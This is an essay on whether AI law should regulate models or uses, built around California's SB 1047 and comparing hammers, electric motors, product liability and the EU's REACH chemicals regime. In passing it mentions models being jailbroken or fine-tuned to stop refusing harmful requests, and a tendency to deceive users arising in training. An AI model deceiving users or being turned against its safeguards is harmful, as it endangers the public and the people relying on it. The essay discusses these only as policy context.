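# Regulatory precedents for general-purpose and dual-use technologies in the debate over regulating AI models or AI uses

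## The dispute over regulating AI models or AI uses

A legislature that wants to prevent harm from AI has to decide whom to regulate. Some laws and bills apply to the company that trains a model, before anyone knows what customers will do with it. Others apply to the bank, hospital or employer that uses the model, or to anyone who commits fraud with its help. Opponents of laws on models often argue that governments have historically regulated what people do with a technology and left the technology itself alone. The history of chemicals, medicines, pesticides, hazardous materials, encryption, exports, firearms, electricity and software offers a test of that claim, because in each of these fields governments have had to choose between regulating makers and regulating users.

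An upstream rule binds whoever makes or first supplies a technology, before anyone knows its final use. For example, a law may require chemical manufacturers to test a new substance before selling it. A downstream rule binds whoever builds the technology into a product or uses it, as when a law forbids employers to discriminate among applicants, whether or not they use software. In the AI debate, a model-level rule is an upstream rule that applies to a model because of its properties, such as the computing power used to train it. A use-level rule is a downstream rule that covers an application or conduct, such as hiring, diagnosis or fraud.

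A general-purpose technology, such as the computer, has many unrelated uses, most of which its maker does not choose. A dual-use item has both civilian uses and military or otherwise seriously harmful ones. A pathogen culture, for example, could be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. The two categories overlap, but a pathogen culture is not general-purpose because it has very few uses. Large AI models plausibly belong to both categories, which may be why people who argue about them cite such different precedents.

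A developer trains a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A deployer uses a model in a product or service, as a bank would if it used GPT-4 to process loan applications. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Meta's Llama 3 is one such open-weight model. People usually alter these models by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a model behaves.

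*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the generality of these models to how developers train them. A language model learns to fill in missing words, and so forms an internal representation of language that is useful for tasks nobody had in mind. Developers of general-purpose models therefore usually don't know what their models will be used for or whom they might hurt, whereas the builder of an older credit-scoring system knew that it would score credit and roughly whom it might hurt.

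### California's SB 1047

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe California's SB 1047 as the most prominent American proposal for a model-level rule. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. From 2027 a state agency was to reset both operation counts every year, while the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

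Computation is not harmful in itself, so using it as a regulatory trigger needs a justification. Wiener gave his in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill's March version. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. The largest models of the time had probably used about 10^25 operations, and testers had seen warning signs in them, so he thought it prudent to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangerous abilities before release. Crossing that threshold required a developer to begin testing but was not a finding that the model was dangerous.

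The developer had to look for "critical harm", a term with a high threshold. It covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The bill did not cover biased hiring software or ordinary fraud.

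Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modifications by others, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

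The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a covered model's training and the operation of all copies and derivatives, but only those under the developer's control. Enforcement lay with the attorney general, who could sue for damages and injunctions. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

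Much of this was milder than Wiener's first proposal. The March version had no cost threshold, and it also covered models that performed similarly to one trained with 10^26 operations. Before training, developers had to decide whether they could make a "positive safety determination" ruling out hazardous capabilities, and they had to certify any such determination to a new Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that a developer who could not make the determination could still train the model under safeguards. But those safeguards included a kill switch for all copies and derivatives on all computers, which a developer of open-weight models could hardly have promised.

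In August, Wiener removed the perjury penalty, dropped the Frontier Model Division and changed the legal standard for developers (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The earlier standard was "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, according to SiliconANGLE's *California advances AI regulation bill amid Silicon Valley concerns* (2024), while the final text required reasonable care. This change matters because the common law of torts already obliges AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others, as Kohler and Klaus point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024). On their reading, the amended bill mostly spelled out how to meet this existing duty and let the state act before a disaster as well as after one.

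Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities.

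These reasons support different conclusions. The point about deployment is the argument for regulating uses. The point about small models is that a model-level rule covered too few models, and the natural fix would be a broader model-level rule. In a reply included in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener noted that one of the governor's criticisms was that the bill did not go far enough. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted". The veto is therefore rather weak evidence of a verdict for regulating uses, though people sometimes cite it as one.

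### The case for each side

The case for use-level rules starts from the fact that a general-purpose model has no single purpose to regulate. The same model can screen job applicants, draft legal documents and write children's stories. The main worries are discrimination in hiring, invented facts and leaked confidences in legal work, and unsuitable content in children's stories, and each field already has its own laws and experts. Wang and colleagues argue that, apart from their applications, models have little in common except technical properties such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm. A threshold based on these properties can cover a harmless climate model and miss a small misinformation bot. Testing before release is of limited help because a model's effects depend on how people downstream prompt it, fine-tune it and fit it into their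 work. Developers cannot foresee most of those uses, and the law generally does not hold people liable for what they could not foresee. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that callers plan. Opponents of SB 1047 such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made much the same argument by comparing models to everyday tools and machines.

Supporters of model-level rules point to harms that rules on users would address too late or not at all. Someone planning a massacre with a biological weapon is already breaking the gravest laws, and another prohibition will not deter him. A model that cannot or will not help him might, and the developer is best placed to ensure that it doesn't help. Harm can also arise without a malicious user. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critical of SB 1047's trigger, observe that a tendency to deceive would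 arise during training, and that users have little ability to detect it and might be its victims. A supporter of the bill argued on the blog thezvi that once a company has built an unsafe system, there is no way to enforce limits on use against the users, let alone against the system. Perhaps five to ten American firms build the most advanced models, while many millions of people use them, so a duty on developers places the burden on those with the money and expertise and leaves everyone else free to experiment. Damages paid afterwards are also a poor remedy for irreversible harm.

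The positions are closer than the slogans suggest, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act already impose duties on both model providers and deployers. Wang and colleagues accept technology-specific rules as a last resort, when a technology-neutral rule is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the technology-specific rule outweigh its harms. They think the risk of catastrophe from general-purpose AI can justify such rules. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely such catastrophes are and whether anyone can write a trigger that applies to the right models.

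The critics of SB 1047 have so far had the stronger argument about the bill's trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024 that outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Models of this type also improve when they use more computing power to reason after training, which a count of training operations does not include.

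But the same authors deny that regulating uses is less burdensome. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments and risk management plans for any AI system that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, banking, insurance and the like. On their reading, a small firm that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They would rather regulate companies that meet a threshold, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a rule would still apply upstream of use, but its threshold would go out of date more slowly.

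### What a precedent can show

A regulatory regime that has run for decades is evidence that makers can comply and still sell their goods, and that officials can check compliance. It also provides data on what the regime costs and who bears that cost. Its failures are often the most instructive part. Wang and colleagues cite the European Union's legislation on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. This gave them crops with the traits they wanted that fell outside the law, but it may have created risks as great as or greater than those the law was meant to prevent. A compute threshold could similarly lead AI developers to use methods that fall outside it but carry comparable risks.

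However, a precedent cannot show that a new technology resembles the old one in the respect that matters. That takes a separate argument, based on facts about the new technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan make such an argument by comparing medicines with banking. Regulating the product makes sense for medicines, because drug development changes little from year to year and a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of what the firm does next. A lapse inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a dangerous one overnight, so it makes sense to regulate the bank itself. They think that frontier AI is more like banking. They may well be right, but a long and successful history of bank supervision would not show that they are. Similarly, telephone makers' freedom from liability is a useful guide only if a model contributes to a crime in the way a telephone does.

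The historical claim that governments regulate uses and never technologies is easier to test, because a single sound counterexample would disprove it. Nuclear power appears to be one, since governments control access to nuclear materials and how plants are run. This example does not settle whether governments should treat AI the same way.

The regimes can be compared by who carries the duty, what triggers it, and what happens when someone downstream departs from the maker's terms. SB 1047 placed most of the duty on the developer, though operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The duty was triggered when the computing operations used in training and their cost exceeded set amounts.

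The hard cases are those in which someone breaks the developer's terms. If a developer published a model's weights under a licence that forbade weapons work, and a stranger removed the safeguards, the bill did not require the developer to shut down the stranger's copy, which was outside its control. But the developer had to consider such tampering beforehand, because its testing procedure had to cover later modifications and its duty of reasonable care extended to derivatives. If the stranger's fine-tuning was large enough to cross the bill's thresholds, the stranger also became a developer, with a developer's duties. The original developer could not use the licence to pass its own liability on to the stranger, because the bill voided any contract term that shifted liability to users in exchange for access.

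## The hammer and electric-motor analogies against SB 1047

Soon after SB 1047 passed the California Senate in May 2024, Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024). He defined a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as a specific implementation that meets particular customers' needs. By these definitions, an electric motor is a technology that becomes an application when somebody puts it in a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

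Ng's next premise, which he credited to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is that safety is a property of applications and not of technologies. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining only its electric motor. He added that nobody knows how to build a motor or a model that cannot be used to cause harm. Anyone who has an open-weight model can fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests, and Ng wrote that there was no known defence against this. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety training.

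Ng expected that if a law made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully, they would either shut down or make motors too small for most purposes. The law might prevent some guided bombs, but everyone would also lose blenders, electric vehicles and dialysis machines. He argued that SB 1047 was such a law because its definition of a "hazardous capability" might make developers liable if someone used their model to do, for example, $500 million of damage, which he thought no developer could rule out. He concluded that legislators should assess particular applications and perhaps ban some, such as certain types of munitions.

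The premise about safety is only partly true. A blender with a sound motor can still be unsafe, because the lid may come off while the blades are turning. But a motor that catches fire makes any blender unsafe, and an engineer can discover this by testing the motor alone. Similarly, testing a model might show that it gives competent help with a nerve agent, even though no test of the model could show that every product built on it is safe.

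Ng used the electric-motor analogy again in an essay for TIME at the end of August 2024, just after the State Assembly passed the bill. He added that a computer manufacturer cannot guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack into a bank, and that a pencil manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will write illegal speech. He also gave two examples of the regulation he preferred, neither of which has much to do with weapons or attacks on power grids. The US Senate had voted unanimously for the Defiance Act, which deals with non-consensual deepfake pornography, and the Federal Trade Commission had acted against fake product reviews.

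In his letter, Ng had written that safety was not a property of technologies at all. In the essay, he made the weaker claim that safety depends "much more" on the application than on the technology, and that benefit or harm "almost always" arises from applications. This view is compatible with placing a duty on developers in exceptional cases, and SB 1047 addressed only exceptional harms. Ng acknowledged that amendments had made the bill "less bad" by removing the perjury penalty and adding cost thresholds. But his examples still concerned manufacturers who cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse their products, and he did not discuss the bill's change that month to a standard of reasonable care.

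### Hammers, word processors and the Macintosh

The hammer analogy comes from Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) wrote that if someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law holds the attacker to account, but legislators do not create a separate legal regime for making hammers. He presented this as an instance of a historical rule. He argued that no single law governs how companies build computers, and that Congress placed no burdens on the technical protocols that carry internet traffic, web pages and email. Perault published the post in January 2025, four months after the veto of SB 1047, so he was arguing against any model-level bills that followed.

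During the debate over SB 1047, other opponents made the same argument with other tools. In April 2024, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the laboratory Answer.AI, sent the bill's authors *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024). He compared a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser, whose developers also cannot ensure that nobody ever uses them for harm. He argued that if the law made the makers of such tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them. He wanted California to regulate the riskiest uses of AI instead, for example in healthcare, criminal justice and essential infrastructure.

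Howard's point about legal costs is stronger than his comparison with calculators. Many small developers build on open-weight models that a large company trains and gives away. If fear of liability led Meta to stop releasing its Llama models, these developers would be worse off, even though the $100 million threshold that Wiener later added would have exempted almost all small developers from the bill.

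Howard (2024), in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, also pointed out that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence came from a text about AI systems, not models. In Ng's terms, the drafters had taken a definition meant for blenders and applied it to motors. The criticism was fair, but a legislature could have fixed the wording without giving up on regulating models.

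Dean Ball's analogy was the personal computer. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he asked readers to imagine a bill in 1984, the year Apple launched the Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm someone did with a computer. He thought it obvious that the computing industry would be worse today if it had passed. This is plausible, although the bill he imagined was much harsher than the amended SB 1047.

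Ball was more careful than the others about what his analogy could prove. He allowed that AI might be nothing like the computer, and that models might become so dangerous that releasing them without extensive testing would be wildly irresponsible. In that case, he wrote, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to reduce the harm. He objected that nobody had shown in 2024 that this was true. His argument was therefore about the burden of proof, and new evidence about what models can do could rebut it. Such evidence could not rebut Perault's claim about how governments have always behaved, though that claim can be checked against history.

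The Macintosh was subject to some regulation. By 1984 the Federal Communications Commission already limited the radio interference that home computers could cause, and manufacturers had to meet those limits however customers used the machines. The nearest equivalent of SB 1047's computing threshold would have applied to supercomputers, not home computers. The United States did regulate supercomputers by performance, through export controls. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) wrote that the controls of the 1990s measured machines in theoretical operations per second, and that the same restrictions would apply to today's smartphones.

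This is a good argument against fixed thresholds, and SB 1047's drafters partly anticipated it by letting a state agency revise the operation counts. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Perault's history, because a law that requires a licence for a computer above a certain speed regulates the computer by its properties. The controls restricted sales to certain countries, not the design of the machines, so they are only a partial counterexample.

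### Misuse and carelessness under the bill

Ng's prediction about motor makers and Ball's about computer makers both assume a law that holds manufacturers responsible for whatever their customers do. Several opponents described SB 1047 this way. Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the bill held developers liable for major crimes that third parties committed with their models. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quotes Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, as saying that the bill harmed open-source development by "applying liability to downstream use".

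A third party's crime could have led to a lawsuit under the bill, but the attorney general would also have had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties, for example by skipping the required tests or failing to take reasonable care. In a July 2024 letter to a16z and Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer failed to evaluate a model or mitigate catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe then occurred (Wiener, 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). The final text was somewhat broader, since the attorney general could also act on an imminent threat to public safety, but it still did not make developers liable for misuse alone.

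LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, criticised an earlier version of the bill for holding developers liable only when they failed to adopt specified precautions. The institute wanted developers to bear the risk of harm from their systems, because AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and bearing that risk would encourage them to keep looking for better safeguards. This proposal is much closer than the bill to the law that Ng feared.

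Ball's subtler objection was that reasonable care might become strict liability, or liability without fault, in practice. One kind of critical harm involved giving precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. He thought users could jailbreak nearly all existing models into doing this, depending on how a court defined "precise instructions". A developer's safety plan would be only one of the things a jury could consider, and after a catastrophe the jury might well decide that whatever the developer had done was not enough.

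I expect this risk to be greatest for open-weight models. If no safeguard can withstand fine-tuning, a developer is hardly careless for failing to include one. But releasing the model might still be careless, and the bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. So the motor analogy misdescribes the bill's legal standard, but Ng and Ball had a point about what that standard might mean for developers who publish their weights.

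### Wiener's engine and a16z's reply

When Vox journalist Kelsey Piper told Wiener in an interview that some critics compared the bill to making engine makers liable for car accidents, he replied, "And they are." He said that someone injured in a crash can sue the engine maker if the engine's design contributed to it, but would have to prove negligence. AI developers were already in the same position, he said, and their existing liability was far broader than the bill's, because anyone who suffers harm can sue under tort law, whereas only the attorney general could sue under the bill.

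Wiener's account of engines slightly understates their makers' liability. In California and most other states, people injured by a defective product can often recover without proving negligence, and Wiener himself noted in the same interview that strict liability is the rule for most product liability. More importantly, his reply covers only cases in which the engine is defective. It doesn't cover a driver who deliberately steers a car with a working engine into a crowd, which is the case that resembles Ng's guided bomb.

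In its August 2024 letter, a16z disputed that developers already faced such broad liability. It argued that contracts usually govern software use, and that courts then tend to bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is true of many disputes between a software company and its customers, but it has little bearing on the worst harms in SB 1047. The victims of a chemical weapon suffer physical injuries, and probably never signed a contract with the developer. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, made the related point on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the common law has no exemption for harm caused by a computer.

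The firm's claim that the bill created new legal exposure was better supported. Unlike ordinary negligence law, the bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor and imposed penalties tied to the cost of computing power. It would also have added the possibility of a court order to shut down or delete a model. Wiener was right that developers could already be sued, but the bill would still have added to their burden.

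California has since confirmed part of Wiener's position. In AB 316, the California Legislature (2025) barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer whose model helped a terrorist could therefore still argue, as a motor maker would, that the terrorist was to blame.

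### When a component maker answers for the finished product

American courts have long had to decide when the maker of a part should pay for harm that the whole product causes. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published an influential statement of the courts' approach in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A restatement is not a statute, but courts often adopt its rules.

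Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable in two situations. In the first, the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. In the second, the seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Selling the component does not by itself count as substantial participation. Helping to design the part of the product that uses the component may count, but only giving technical advice about the component usually does not.

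The reasoning behind this rule is close to Ng's. A company that sells a non-defective motor to hundreds of customers does not know enough about blenders, dialysis machines and vehicles to check every customer's design, and making it learn would be wasteful. The company that builds the blender already knows about blenders and can better prevent accidents.

If a blender's motor overheats and starts a kitchen fire because its insulation failed at a load it was sold to handle, the motor maker is liable because its defective motor caused the fire. The blender maker is probably liable too, because it sold a defective blender. If the motor is sound but its documentation makes clear that it is suitable only for short bursts, and the blender maker runs it continuously, the blender maker alone should be liable for a resulting fire. However, both companies might be liable if the motor company's engineers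 helped design the blender around that motor.

If someone buys a sound motor and uses it to move the steering fins of a guided bomb, the motor's manufacturer is not liable to the victims under section 5. The motor is not defective, and its manufacturer had no part in designing the bomb. The bomb may not be defective in the legal sense either, since it does what its builder intended.

So American law already does what Ng wants by not holding the motor maker liable for the bomb, and what Wiener wants by holding the maker of a faulty engine liable. Motor makers have long been liable for motors that overheat, and they still make useful motors. Ng is probably right that liability for every bomb would be ruinous, but neither section 5 nor SB 1047 contained such a rule.

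Section 5 is harder to apply to AI, partly because American courts have yet to settle when software counts as a product, but mainly because it is unclear what would make a model defective. Under the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its absence makes the product not reasonably safe. No alternative design for a motor would let it turn the blades of a blender but not the fins of a bomb. Developers, however, train models to answer questions about chemistry homework and refuse questions about nerve agents, although the refusals are imperfect. If one developer's model refuses far more reliably than another's and is nearly as useful for other purposes, an injured person could argue that the second model has a defective design, but could not make an equivalent argument against the maker of a sound motor.

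### Rules on motors and hand tools

Governments regulate electric motors themselves, though Perault's historical claim and Ng's advice to regulate the blender and not its motor might suggest otherwise. The US Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for many types of electric motor, and the European Union does the same under Regulation 2019/1781. These rules bind manufacturers and importers and apply according to a motor's type and power, whether the buyer puts it in a pump, a fan or a conveyor belt. They generally do not cover the small brushed motors in household blenders.

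These are upstream rules, so they refute the claim that governments never regulate a general-purpose component. But their purpose is to save energy, so they give little support to the idea that a motor maker should worry about what its customers might do.

Rules for explosive atmospheres are a closer precedent because they regulate the motor itself, though only because of where someone intends to use it. In a refinery or a flour mill, a spark or a hot surface on a motor can ignite gas or dust. The European Union's Directive 2014/34/EU requires the manufacturer of a motor intended for such places to design it to prevent this, and to show that it meets the requirements before selling it. For the more dangerous settings, an independent body must examine the design. In the United States, workplace safety rules require the employer to use equipment suitable for the hazard.

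The European directive does require manufacturers to account for misuse they can reasonably anticipate. In practice, this covers careless installers and operators who push a machine too hard, but not someone who wants to cause an explosion at the refinery.

Hammers have fewer rules of their own. American workplace regulations require employers to keep hand tools in safe condition, and the construction rules require wooden handles to be tight and free of splinters and cracks. Hammer makers come under general consumer law. In the United States they must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall. In the European Union a consumer product must be safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Perault is therefore right that hammers have no separate regime of the kind he describes, but the law still applies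 to how companies make them, and a manufacturer whose hammer heads fly off can face action from regulators as well as injured customers.

None of these rules requires a hammer maker to prevent murder, for good reason. A hammer adds little to what a murderer could do with a rock, and nobody can make one that drives nails but can't be used to hit people. Punishing the murderer also works fairly well when there are only a few victims. Perault's analogy therefore supports leaving developers alone when a model adds little to what its user could do anyway. SB 1047 had a similar exception for readily available information.

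At least one rule about electric motors does concern malicious use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which governments coordinate their nuclear export controls, lists certain frequency changers, which control the speed of motors. Factories use them in ordinary machinery, but they can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The list defines them by technical properties such as output frequency and precision. Participating governments require exporters to obtain a licence, even though building an illicit nuclear weapon is already a serious crime almost everywhere.

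Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported SB 1047, thought motors were the wrong comparison. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, he replied to Ng that explosives are also a dual-use technology, and that governments regulate how companies make and distribute them and to whom they sell them. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that governments regulate only uses. But explosives have few uses, and nearly all of them depend on the property that makes explosives dangerous. A model that can write a wedding speech and might help with a pathogen is unlike both explosives and motors. Marcus's comparison, like Ng's, assumes an answer to the question of how dangerous models are.

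## How the EU regulates chemicals before sale

Many industrial chemicals are closer to general-purpose technologies than explosives are. Ethyl acetate, for example, thins paint, removes nail varnish and decaffeinates coffee, and its manufacturer does not choose among these uses. The European Union still requires the manufacturer to meet certain duties before selling it. The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), usually called REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). It came into force in June 2007 and created the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

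REACH also binds downstream users, meaning businesses such as paint factories and garages that use chemicals in their work. Under the principle in Article 1, manufacturers, importers and downstream users must each ensure that the substances they make, sell or use do not harm people or the environment.

### Registration and the chemical safety report

The REACH article that requires registration is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with ECHA, whatever its customers plan to do with it. REACH exempts some uses that other laws cover, such as in medicines and food, and treats the active ingredients of approved pesticides as already registered. It also exempts polymers, which include most plastics, but someone must register the building blocks they are made from. A company can notify ECHA and try out a new substance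 with named customers for five years before registering it.

In the registration file, the company identifies the substance and its known uses, explains how to handle it safely and summarises the test results. The company must submit all the relevant information it has, and the minimum required rises with the quantity it makes or imports each year.

| Yearly quantity per company | Main information added at this level |
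|---|---|
| 1 tonne | Physical and chemical properties, irritation and allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term toxicity to water fleas and algae |
| 10 tonnes | A toxicity study in animals lasting about 28 days, a screening test for effects on reproduction, short-term toxicity to fish |
| 100 tonnes | Proposals for a 90-day animal study, a study of effects on unborn young and long-term tests on aquatic life |
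| 1,000 tonnes | Proposals for fuller studies of reproduction and development and, in some cases, of cancer |

At the two highest tonnage levels, companies propose tests instead of submitting results, because ECHA wants to prevent unnecessary animal testing. Older substances made at 1 to 10 tonnes need only physical and chemical data if nothing suggests a particular hazard. Companies that register the same substance normally submit their hazard data together and share the cost of testing.

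Tonnage is a rough guide to how much of a substance might reach people, rivers and soil, but not to how poisonous it is. Five tonnes of a potent toxin therefore require fewer tests than 5,000 tonnes of something mild. The advantage of tonnage is that a company knows it before doing any tests, whereas a rule based on toxicity would require measuring toxicity first.

From 10 tonnes a year, the company must also write a chemical safety report. It first assesses whether the substance harms health, burns or explodes, damages the environment, or persists and builds up in living things. If the substance is hazardous, the company must then estimate exposure for each use it has identified and write exposure scenarios. These describe the conditions for safe use, such as how long a worker may handle the substance, what ventilation the room needs and what should happen to the waste.

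### Information up and down the supply chain

Suppliers of hazardous substances must give business customers a safety data sheet, which covers topics such as first aid, storage and toxicity. A supplier that had to write a chemical safety report also attaches the relevant exposure scenarios. A paint manufacturer that buys the substance then passes on the relevant parts to its own customers.

A customer must also tell its supplier if it learns of a new hazard or if the recommended precautions seem inadequate. When such information affects the precautions or reveals a new hazard, the supplier must update the data sheet and send it to every business it has supplied in the previous 12 months. Customers also have the right to tell the supplier about a use it has not considered and ask it to assess that use.

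Suppose a company makes 50 tonnes a year of a flammable solvent whose vapour is harmful to breathe. It must provide the information for the 1-tonne and 10-tonne levels and write a chemical safety report with exposure scenarios. Its known customers clean metal parts in closed machines, so it writes a scenario that requires a sealed machine, an extraction fan and gloves for workers unloading the parts. If production later reaches 100 tonnes, the company must immediately tell ECHA what additional information the company needs.

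A furniture restorer buys five tonnes of the solvent a year and wipes it onto wood by hand in an open workshop, a use the scenario does not cover. The restorer can describe this use to the supplier in writing. The supplier must assess the use before the next delivery or within a month, whichever is later. It may find that hand-wiping is safe with better ventilation and shorter shifts, and write a new scenario. If it decides it cannot support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must explain why in writing to the restorer and ECHA, and include its reasons with the information it supplies.

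The restorer could instead make its precautions at least as strict as those in the scenario, for example by buying a closed machine. Or it could keep wiping by hand if it writes its own chemical safety report, applies the precautions in the report and notifies ECHA. The notification briefly describes the use and its conditions. HSA's *Downstream Users*, a guide from Ireland's chemicals regulator, recommends that most businesses submit it through a web form. ECHA does not have to approve the use. A restorer who used less than a tonne a year could skip the full report, but would still have to control the risks and notify ECHA.

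A customer can therefore lawfully depart from the supplier's conditions, even against the supplier's advice, by taking responsibility for showing that the use is safe. This arrangement depends on the customer's honesty and competence. It does not stop customers who want to hurt people, so a separate EU law requires sellers to check who buys certain ingredients for explosives.

### Evaluation, authorisation and restriction

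After registration, ECHA examines proposals for further tests and checks some files against the legal requirements. National authorities investigate substances that worry them and can demand information beyond the standard list. This evaluation is mainly about the substance, although authorities consider how people are exposed to substances when deciding which ones to investigate.

Regulators select substances for authorisation based on their properties, then decide which uses to authorise. ECHA keeps a list of "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or persist in the environment and build up in living things. The list had 253 entries in February 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, moves some of these substances to a second list and sets a date after which nobody may sell or use them without authorisation for the particular use. For trichloroethylene,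 a solvent that causes cancer, the date was in April 2016.

A company that wants authorisation to keep using a substance must submit a safety report and an analysis of the alternatives. The Commission grants authorisation if the company can adequately control the risk. For some of the most worrying substances, it does so only if the company shows that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The Commission reviews each authorisation after a set period.

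Restriction can apply to a substance or to one of its uses, at any tonnage. The EU bans the sale of asbestos fibres altogether, but it bans lead in jewellery only above a certain concentration and does not ban lead itself. The burden of proof for restriction falls on the authorities, who must show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk, whereas companies must supply the data for registration and make the case for authorisation.

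### How well REACH works

The final registration deadline for substances already on the market was 31 May 2018, according to a European Parliament summary of the law. By then companies had registered more than 20,000 substances, so the rule has produced a lot of data while still allowing many substances to be sold.

However, much of the data is poor. When a company submits a file, ECHA checks that it is complete but not that the studies in it are adequate. A company can therefore start selling a chemical with inadequate data, and a fuller check may come years later or not at all. REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5 percent of the files at each tonnage level, and the Commission raised this minimum to 20 percent in 2020. ECHA reported that by the end of 2023 it had checked about a fifth of full registrations.

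The "no data, no market" rule has kept out chemicals with no data much more effectively than those with bad data. In 2018, ECHA found important information missing from about three-quarters of the files it checked. This probably overstates the problem, because ECHA chooses many files that already look weak. But in 2015 the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported on a much broader screening of files for substances made at 1,000 tonnes or more, and over half failed at least one of the requirements it examined. A common fault is to omit a test and infer the result from a similar substance without showing that the two are similar enough.

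Restrictions are also slow. Carlos de Prada, who runs the Spanish campaign Hogar sin Tóxicos, says in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) that it can take more than ten years to restrict a substance after it is first identified as dangerous. He adds that manufacturers may then replace it with a similar substance that scientists have studied less. He is a campaigner, but this second problem is familiar in chemical regulation, and seed producers responded similarly when the EU regulated recombinant DNA.

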